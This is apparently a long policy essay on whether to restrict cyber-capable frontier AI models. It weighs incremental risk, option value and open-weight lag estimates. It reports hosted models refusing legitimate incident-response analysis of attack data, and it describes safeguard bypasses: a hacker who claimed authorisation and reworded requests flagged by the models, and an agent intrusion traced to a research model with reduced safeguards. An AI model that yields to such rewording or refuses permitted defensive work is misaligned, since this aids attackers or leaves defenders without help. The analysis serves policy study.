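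There is a tension in the letter. If other models can do the same work, defenders can switch to them, and the order does them little harm. But if defenders badly need the best model, attackers probably want it too. The signatories' position makes most sense for Fable 5, because its safeguards were supposed to block offensive uses while leaving the rest available to defenders. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos told Hendrix (2026) that defenders also need AI to automate security monitoring and attack detection, and that Fable 5 had looked very promising for this.

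James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, went further than the letter and called the ban irrelevant. He counted at least four other countries with hacking capabilities equal or nearly equal to those of the United States, and said China had announced two or three programs that find vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. He wrote that most new AI risks "appear to be incremental". This argument is reasonable for states but applies much less to amateurs, who cannot draw on the skills of a foreign intelligence service. China's announcements are also weaker evidence of what its programs can do than tests would be.

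In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) makes an argument about ordinary criminals. He describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, which obtained the hacker's files, found that he often gave only vague instructions and let the model work out the details. He told the models that the companies had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

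Neither model was at the frontier by June 2026, and Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines. He concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should work on making systems more secure. The case is good evidence that an amateur could already do a lot without Mythos, but it doesn't show how much more this hacker could have done with it.

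### What developers' safety frameworks allow when a rival goes first

Developers have applied similar reasoning in their own safety frameworks, which are voluntary documents that set out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain level of capability. Some frameworks now make those safeguards depend partly on what rivals do.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

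OpenAI has not settled what will become of this clause. In May 2026 it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It still used the existing thresholds on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At the end of that month OpenAI was working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

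Anthropic made a larger change. The first version of its policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic explains the change in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research.

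Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their protections. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

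OpenAI's clause loosens a requirement when a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic's promises apply only when Anthropic is well ahead or its rivals behave well. If a careless rival has an equal model, neither company has to meet its own strictest standard. But Anthropic's promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. A lead in hacking, such as Mythos had, would not trigger them by itself.

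Amazon's threshold for dangerous cyber capability depends on what other tools can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum's list of cyber thresholds, accurate as of January 2026, a model meets Amazon's threshold if it gives a moderately skilled attacker material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The same model can therefore fall back below the threshold as public tools improve, even if Amazon doesn't change the rule. OpenAI and Meta define their thresholds by the dangerous capability itself, such as finding and exploiting zero-days in well-protected software, and do not mention what other tools can do.

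### Whether a rival really matches the model

Much of the argument in June depended on a forecast. Moussouris wrote that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos "within months". Uren acknowledged that in an independent evaluation Kimi 2.5 had been worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than the leading American models of its time. If a rival model will not match Mythos until the autumn, an attacker in June cannot use it in place of Mythos, so the lead is real until then.

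Supporters of the incremental-risk view can accept this and include time in the calculation. If rivals are L months behind, a restriction is worth roughly L times its monthly benefit. In the invented example, the monthly benefit was 13, so the restriction is worth 52 with a four-month lead and 13 with a one-month lead. An approaching rival therefore reduces a restriction's value without eliminating it, and the remaining value depends on the measured lag and on what defenders do with the time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief "defender's window" before these capabilities become widely available, though OpenAI has an interest in selling its models to defenders.

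Anthropic's tests are also limited because they covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. Some of those tasks involved flaws that were already public, so the models may have read about them in training. The Frontier Model Forum warns of a similar problem with hacking challenges whose solutions are online. Even if a model succeeds on a short piece of code without having seen the answer, that is little evidence that it can do the hardest part of the work, which is knowing where to look in a huge program.

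Stamos himself told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. He explained that someone can give Mythos the whole of Linux's core code or the Firefox browser, let it search for hours, and then ask it for complete chains of exploits. This is expensive; he said that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had spent about a million dollars running Mythos over its own code. Amazon did not claim to have got a fully autonomous attack out of Fable 5.

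The best defence of the narrow comparison is that it answered the question officials faced, which was whether the behaviour Amazon's bypass unlocked in Fable 5 was new. Mythos's capabilities don't matter for this purpose if the bypass doesn't reach them. This defence works for Fable 5 as long as nobody finds a broader bypass. It does not work for Mythos 5, which the order also covered and which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An official who applied the incremental test consistently could have left Fable 5 online and still had grounds to limit Mythos 5 to vetted organisations.

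### A baseline that rises with each release

Suppose that officials restrict a model only if it adds more than 15% to the existing risk. Ten models come out one after another, and each adds 10% to the risk left by the one before. Every model passes, but the risk is about 1.6 times its starting level after five releases and about 2.6 times after ten. Officials have allowed a total increase of about 160% without deciding that it was acceptable. Each release also adds more risk than the last, because it adds 10% of a larger total. The first adds 10% of the original risk, and the tenth adds almost 24%.

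An analyst can keep the baseline fixed, so that a newer model doesn't become acceptable just because last year's was nearly as dangerous. Anthropic does this in one part of its current policy, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That threshold depends on whether a model can replace experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and a footnote explains that "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

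Anthropic's regular risk reports are another partial remedy because they assess the overall level of risk as well as what a new model adds. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi notes that the aim is to be candid even when a model poses a risk but adds little to the total because rivals' models already pose it.

But measuring risk against a fixed baseline doesn't make a restriction more effective. If the first nine models are already available, withholding the tenth prevents only the last increase, and the risk stays at about 2.4 times its original level. The incremental-risk view is therefore right about what one restriction achieves, but a government can't use it to judge whether the total risk has become too high, or whether it should have stopped releases at the fourth model. For that, officials need a limit on total risk, set before the releases reach it. They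 would also have to account for improving defences, which can lower the risk between releases and which the example leaves out.

### When each developer cites the others

If two developers finish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk, given that the other is going ahead. But if both rely on this argument, both release, and the world gets a large new risk that neither accepts responsibility for. The calculation is correct for each company but leaves out the option of both holding back.

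Anthropic uses the same problem to justify its policy, and it has a point. A company that holds back alone may lose customers and influence while the danger arrives anyway. Anthropic therefore promises restraint on condition that other companies show it too, which removes the disadvantage of going first. But it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions apply, and it will be making that judgment itself while under commercial pressure.

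OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's gives some protection against a race to the bottom. If every developer followed it, safeguards could fall only to just above those of the least careful developer. However, anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so that minimum may be very low once such a model reaches the same capability.

A government, unlike a single company, can judge several models together. Officials could ask how much risk Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 add compared with having neither, rather than how much Fable 5 adds when GPT-5.5 is already available, and then apply the same rule to both. This would address cases where companies in the same country cite each other's models. It would not address cases where an American company cites a model from Moonshot or Z.AI, because Washington does not control their releases. In June, the letter's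 signatories and Anthropic both pointed to a Chinese model.

### Whether an agency can judge the baseline

To apply the incremental test, an agency has to know what every other relevant model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's report shows how hard this is. Testers give models different tools and instructions, so one developer's results are hard to compare with another's. Some tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best models. Simulated networks often have no defenders. Several developers set their thresholds at "significant" or "material" help to an attacker, but they have not agreed on how much help that is.

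Secret capabilities are even harder to assess. The letter's signatories thought it likely that the Chinese government had better models than any Chinese company had published. If so, restricting Mythos would deny that government little. Outsiders can't check this, and the agencies that might know would be reluctant to publish it. Lewis argued that if the US government had intelligence showing a real risk, it should have released some of it.

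An agency doesn't always need to know everything rivals have, though. It can run the disputed task on models that anyone can use, as Anthropic did with at least one rival model within hours of the order. The results set a minimum baseline, since attackers may also have better tools that nobody has seen. Such tools can make the test overstate what the new model adds, but not understate it. If even this upper estimate is small, officials can leave the model alone without knowing anything about China's classified programs.

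With this shortcut, officials can clear a model when public rivals do equally well on a fair and sufficiently broad set of tasks. When the rivals do worse, the decision is harder, because the true added risk could be anything from almost nothing to the whole measured gap. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework cannot account for kinds of risk that nobody has yet thought of. In both situations, officials must decide which mistake they would rather make, and they cannot use the formula for added risk to choose.

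## The argument that a released capability cannot be recalled

On the irreversibility view, officials who cannot tell how much a model adds should lean towards restricting it, because they can later lift a needless restriction. Özcan and colleagues applied this argument in July 2025 to open-weight models, which they say come with "no undo button". They wrote that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far was not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Since nobody was systematically testing these models in advance, people might recognise a dangerous one only after someone had misused it.

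On its own, this reasoning could justify withholding almost any model. Economists have a more exact version that can be used to calculate the value of waiting, including when that value is zero.

### Option value

The precise version of this argument comes from work on the environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who delay the road can still build it later, but they cannot quickly restore a forest once it is cut down. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

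Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made a similar argument about developing land. Fisher later set out the simplest form of their model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A planner can develop a piece of land now or later, and development is permanent. Nobody yet knows how much the land will be worth developed or preserved, but everyone will know by the start of the second period. If the planner develops now, that knowledge comes too late to use. If the planner waits, it can guide the choice. The option value is what this is worth:

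option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D and P are the later benefits of development and preservation, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts before choosing, and the second is the result for someone who must choose knowing only the averages.

The difference is never negative, because a person who knows more can always make the same choice as before. Fisher points out that the difference does not depend on risk aversion, and that waiting gains nothing if the planner learns nothing from it. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older concept that did depend on risk aversion. The OECD still uses that name for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

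The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned the idea into a rule for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay for the option of preventing it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this payment as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in, and says the premium is worth paying in many settings. Under his separate principle for catastrophes, regulators take special precautions against the worst case. An official who would restrict a model no matter how small the chance of disaster is relying on the catastrophe principle, because option value depends on the odds.

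### A month of testing

Suppose, in an invented example, that releasing a model would bring 5 units of benefit a month. There is a 10% chance that it would also do 30 units of harm a month, and otherwise it would do none. One month of testing would show whether it does harm. Rivals will match the model after L months, and from then on the same benefits and harms occur whether or not the model was released.

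The average harm is 3 units a month, so release is worth 2 units a month on average. If L is 6 and the developer publishes the weights now, the release is worth 12 units.

If the developer tests first, it gains nothing in the first month. If the model is safe, which has a 90% chance, the developer then publishes it and gains 5 units in each of the remaining five months, or 25 in total. If the model is harmful, the developer withholds it and gains nothing. The expected gain from testing first is therefore 90% of 25, or 22.5 units.

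To a developer who ignored the coming test result, publishing a month late would seem to be worth 10 units (five months at 2 units each), compared with 12 for publishing now. The test raises the value of waiting from 10 to 22.5, so the option value is 12.5. Sunstein's premium is the 2 units that the developer gives up by losing a month. Subtracting the premium from the option value leaves waiting 10.5 units better than publishing now.

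A shorter lead leaves the premium unchanged but reduces the option value, because there are fewer months of harm to avoid. Waiting beats publishing only if 4.5 × (L − 1) is more than 2 × L, so L must exceed 1.8 months.

| Months until rivals match (L) | Publish the weights now | Test for a month, then decide | Open hosted access now, withdraw it if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
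| 6 | 12 | 22.5 | 24.5 |
| 12 | 24 | 49.5 | 51.5 |

People on both sides of the June dispute could accept this calculation and still disagree about what to do, because they estimate the quantities differently. Someone who thinks rivals are six weeks behind should publish, and someone who thinks they are six months behind should wait. Even with a six-month lead, publishing is the better choice if the chance of harm is below about 3%, or if the harm would be less than 12.5 units a month.

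A published model remains available forever, but in this example its publication stops causing harm once attackers could have got the same capability elsewhere. For an open-weight model, L should therefore run until something equally useful to attackers is available. A rival's hosted model with good safeguards may match it on every test without being a substitute for attackers. Some damage, such as stolen secrets, also outlasts the lead, which makes waiting more valuable than the example suggests.

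A single L is also a simplification, because people differ in how they can get a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each group its own waiting time. In the illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for a withheld model after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43 years. The chance of finding one is constant over time, so after a year about 61% of these attackers would have a substitute, compared with about 50% of the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it helps the defenders more than the sophisticated attackers. But it helps casual attackers most, because they have almost no other way to get the capability.

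Commey then compared four policies: hosted or gated access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each was best under some assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of cases and controlled access in 18.3%. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The model is useful for identifying which facts matter, but it cannot determine which policy is right. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute.

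### When the provider can withdraw the model

If the developer can withdraw the model, as it can with hosted access, opening access immediately and testing the model at the same time is better than waiting. The first month is worth 2 on average. After that, the developer either continues or shuts the model down, which is worth the same 22.5 as before, for a total of 24.5.

The irreversibility argument is therefore much stronger against publishing weights than against opening hosted access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both hosted models when Lutnick restricted them. Anyone who uses this argument to defend his order has to show that enough of the harm would have remained after a shutdown.

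A small change could reverse this result in the example, because immediate hosted access is only 2 units better than waiting. Waiting is better if attackers collect exploits during the first month, keep using them after a shutdown, and do more than 4 units of harm a month with them until rivals catch up. Distillation could also remove the advantage of immediate access, by giving attackers a harmful capability early, if a month of public access lets rivals catch up more than 0.8 months sooner. Both thresholds are low enough that the comparison could go either way for a real model, depending on how quickly defenders repair flaws and how much rivals learn from the model's answers.

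Some knowledge also spreads before any release. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo treat research itself as irreversible, because people who have learnt to build a bomb will always know how. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, its rivals learnt that such a model was possible. No later restriction could undo that, so keeping this knowledge from rivals cannot count as a benefit of restricting Mythos in June.

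The example also assumes that a hosted model is as useful to defenders as one they run themselves. Commey describes a case in July 2026 where it was not. An autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the response team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The hosted models it tried refused because their safeguards treated the attack data as offensive cyber activity. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Withdrawable access can therefore bring a smaller monthly benefit, and the shortfall has to be subtracted from the 24.5.

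### Why the capability-based trigger needs another defence

Supporters of a capability-based trigger rely on the irreversibility argument, but a person can accept that argument and still reject the trigger. If attackers already have an equal model, L is zero and it makes no difference whether the developer publishes or waits, yet the trigger would still require a restriction.

Hoefer points out that the trigger is broad. This is a smaller problem for the argument from option value, because that argument depends on how likely the harm is. If the chance of harm in the example were 1% instead of 10%, publishing would be worth 28.2 and waiting 24.75, so the developer should publish despite the remaining uncertainty.

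Hoefer writes that the trigger is far easier to administer than an incremental test, and he expects agencies to favour it for that reason, whether or not it is the better rule. If an agency has no idea how far behind rivals are, the presence of a dangerous capability may be the best evidence it has.

However, Commey calls a capability threshold an incomplete rule, because different decisions can be right for two equally capable models. A model that attackers could soon replace is not worth withholding for long, even if it scores as well as one they could not replace for a year. This objection is weaker if crossing the threshold only starts a short review, like the 30 days of voluntary government access in Trump's executive order. In the example, a review of that length would be worthwhile if rivals were at least two months behind. That does not justify continuing a restriction after the agency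 learns that attackers have an equal model.

### Lasting damage from a restriction

Some effects of a restriction are also hard to reverse, although Sunstein's principle assumes that a regulator can preserve the status quo and lift the restriction later. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, argues that strict controls cut off revenue that companies need to develop their next products. The controls also encourage foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers, and foreign governments to create them. Reinsch says this has happened with night vision equipment, communications satellites and high-performance computers. The alternatives may be worse at first, but lifting the controls does not remove them.

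Allies may react in the same way. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, written while Mythos was available only to selected organisations, reports that European allies were asking why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. These allies could try to build their own frontier models, hedge between American and Chinese models, or make deals with the United States. A government that has built its own model is unlikely to give it up because Washington changes a licence rule.

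The calculation should include these losses. In the example, waiting was better than publishing by 10.5 units, about two months of the model's benefits, so publishing would be better if a month's delay caused a lasting loss greater than that. The loss could easily continue after rivals match the model, so a short lead would not limit it. Commey also allows for lasting losses from controlled access, such as those caused by the provider failing or being compromised. As these assumed losses rose across their range, the share of cases in which controlled access was best fell from 25.8% to 12.7%.

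The size of the loss probably depends on how the government restricts the model. A customer who loses a working service on a Friday night has much more reason to distrust the supplier than one who waits a month for a new model while the old one still runs. The objection is therefore more persuasive against the June shutdown than against testing before launch. It does not establish whether customers actually moved to rivals.

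Reinsch does not conclude that governments should stop controlling technology. He thinks that supporters of wide exports ignore how much American technology will end up in China and Russia, and that such leaks matter more now that the United States has a close competitor. He finds no clearly right level of control and would prefer that the country focus on innovating faster. That advice may help American companies stay ahead, but an official assessing a dangerous model still has to decide whether to release it.

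### What testing can reveal

The example assumes that one month of testing reliably shows whether a model is harmful, which favors waiting. If the test instead misses some harmful models but never raises a false alarm, a shorter lead requires a better test to justify the delay. With a six-month lead, waiting still beats publishing if the test catches more than 16% of harmful models, but with a two-month lead it has to catch more than 80%.

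A test also has no option value if officials would make the same decision whatever it showed, in which case the month is lost. Hoefer notes that the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, already examines frontier models, but that the government has published no standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original theory assumes information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This may not hold for AI, because people may have to use the technology to learn what it does. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans argues that if regulators learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. The case is stronger if they can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's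 *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

If only real use reveals the harm, waiting in the example is worth 10, because the developer publishes a month later having learned nothing. Publishing now is worth 12. Opening hosted access is still worth 24.5, because the developer learns from the use and can then withdraw the model. Gans's objection defeats the case for simply waiting, but hosted access, which the developer can reverse, is still the best choice.

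Cyber capabilities are easier to test than most of the harms on that list. Before releasing a model, testers can find out whether it can break into a simulated network, but not how many criminals would use it or how quickly companies would repair their systems in response. In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people could find harms while they could still limit them. Trusted access is only a partial experiment of this kind, because watching vetted companies repair their own software reveals little about what criminals would do.

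Other economists favour a gradual approach. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that when society can learn about the risks of misuse over time, it is best to adopt a technology slowly at first and then faster. They also found that faster progress is a reason for slower adoption if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Their result is about adoption across an economy, so it supports staged release in general but does not give the right delay for a particular model.

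Waiting for information can also turn out to be a mistake. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in early June 2026, and the Hugging Face intrusion came to light the following month. OpenAI traced it mainly to one of its own research models, which had been running in internal cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. The intrusion shows that testing an unreleased model can cause harm, though it does not prove the 2023 letter right. Outsiders may also gain access to a model that is kept from the public. According to Just Security, at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

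### When to stop waiting

Critics can fairly object that irreversibility doesn't determine when to release a model. A model published next year will be just as impossible to recall as one published today, and there will always be more to learn by waiting. An official who considers only these two facts could postpone release indefinitely.

The calculation still implies a deadline, because another month of testing is worthwhile only while rivals are more than 1.8 months away. With a six-month lead, the developer should stop waiting after 4.2 months at the latest, even if the tests have settled nothing. It should probably stop sooner, because several inconclusive months suggest that the next will also reveal little. The deadline is only as accurate as the forecast of L, and it comes sooner if a rival releases a model early.

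Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a more flexible rule for irreversible technologies. A regulator caps how far a company may scale up the technology by each date, and adjusts the planned increases as evidence arrives. The company may know more than the regulator, and is more willing to take risks because it gains more from success or suffers less of the harm. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself on the evidence it has. If the company voluntarily stays below the cap, it has probably learned something that makes caution worthwhile for society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows, and that the regulator has no reason to abandon it later. But their model contains only one company, and they leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

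Commey would tie a period of early access for defenders to specific achievements, such as tested repairs, protected systems and coverage of the open-source software that other programs depend on. Commey would also have the developer say in advance what would reopen the decision, such as the publication of a foreign model's weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, or a failure to deliver promised protections. One official's condition in June, that Fable 5 stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, could have worked this way if it had come with a list of the systems and the repairs they needed.

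## How far rivals are behind

How much a restriction achieves depends on L, the number of months before rivals match the restricted model. The examples so far used invented values for L, but AISI measured it for cyber capabilities in July 2026 and found that the best open-weight models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its tests in December suggest that this gap has roughly held. It is less clear whether the gap applies to Mythos Preview, the April model that Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations, because it was unusually far ahead in at least one skill.

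### How to measure a lag

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, testers give old and new models the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a new open-weight model, and count the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026) did this with an index of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index when its weights were published on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

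The measured lag depends on the starting date. Raschka counts from when a closed model becomes available to the public, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This method would leave out Mythos Preview, which was never available to the public.

The lag is also at a low point on the day an open-weight model is released, and it grows until a better one comes out. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because nobody had published a better open-weight model since its release. A closed model only slightly better than Kimi may go unmatched for months, until the next strong open release.

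The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones, probably because developers can train on public questions or similar ones. Results also vary by subject. CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind on a mixture of cyber, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). AISI found the same model five months behind on short cyber tasks.

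### The UK study of July 2026

AISI chose Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. It gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program works without its source code. The tasks had four levels of difficulty:

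- 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience
- 25 for people with roughly one to three years of security experience
- 19 for people with three to ten years
- 8 for experts with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the average success rates of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months before. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

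AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack by themselves. Its simulated company network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

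The range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the best models of its time, so V4-Pro was at least seven months behind on this test.

In internal tests, AISI had found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months. The gap seems to have narrowed, but the newer figure rests mainly on one model. CAISI (2026) supports that figure with a separate assessment, which also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind in general but only about four in cyber.

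The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for either Opus model. On short tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures again use advertised prices, so the real costs may differ.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. When a model stalls on a network, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders, no security tools and no penalty for setting off alarms.

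The most important limit of AISI's result is that GLM-5.2 matched models from February or earlier, which predate Mythos Preview. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its GLM-5.2 result was "not predictive" of whether future open-weight models would repeat those jumps. Rivals who keep up with steady progress may need longer to match a jump, particularly if it came from a technique they don't know about.

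### How large the Mythos jump was

For *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and drew a straight trend line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the usual pace, the best models would have reached its level around November 2026. GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, was only about three months ahead of the line. Even Anthropic's main American rival was therefore roughly four months of normal progress behind Mythos Preview, although the wide intervals make this difference uncertain.

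Newer and harder benchmarks showed a clear gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some sceptics had said that the two models were equal. Epoch AI says this was because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several older benchmarks were too easy to separate the two.

Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, in which the model is told about a flaw and has to write an attack that uses it. Epoch AI thinks the gain in finding flaws, which is a separate skill, is unclear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent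 as much on it.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools, so most of the flaws that older models could find were gone. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than the earlier tools had. Curl is only one project, and an exceptionally well-checked one, but a big advantage in finding flaws should have shown up there.

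Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Part of this comes from its skill at exploiting flaws, because a model that can write a working attack can check whether a suspected flaw is real.

### What small open models reproduced

AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, made a bolder claim. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, its founder and chief scientist, reports that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the analysis that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. If the claim held for the whole job of finding and exploiting flaws, L would have been zero when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

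The main test used a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets an attacker take over a machine across the network. Fort gave eight models the one function that contained the flaw, explained where the function's input came from, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

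A 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder because detecting it required working out how very large numbers wrap round and become negative. One small open model identified the full chain of errors and produced an essentially correct fix. Kimi K2, an older Moonshot model, produced a partly correct analysis. Others missed the problem, and Qwen3 32B labelled the code robust.

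Fort had already done most of the searching for these models by giving them the right function and often a hint, such as to consider whether numbers could wrap around. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had started from whole programs. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what the small models could do unaided.

After a reader pointed out another problem, Fort tested six of the models on the patched version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model still reported a vulnerability. Only one model was right in all three of its runs.

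Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a model flags all five but also half of the sound ones. An expert who spent half an hour on each of the roughly 5,000 false alarms would need about 2,500 hours. A second model that also caught all five flaws but flagged only 1% of the sound functions would produce about 100 false alarms, which would take about 50 hours to check. Both models would get a perfect score on a test that contained only flawed code. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower than in Fort's test, which used repaired functions that look very much like the broken ones.

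Fort replies that a well-designed system does the searching and checking around the model. It can rank files by how exposed they are, pass suspicious functions to a cheap model, and test the answers. By April, AISLE's full system had found more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities, including all 12 that the makers of the encryption library OpenSSL announced in one release. AISLE later wrote that a UC Berkeley project ranks it first in three of eight categories for finding zero-days with AI. But AISLE's experts built that system, and it has used a range of models, including Anthropic's. Its record shows that skilled people could find serious flaws without Mythos, though an amateur who downloads a small model does not get the system or the experts with it.

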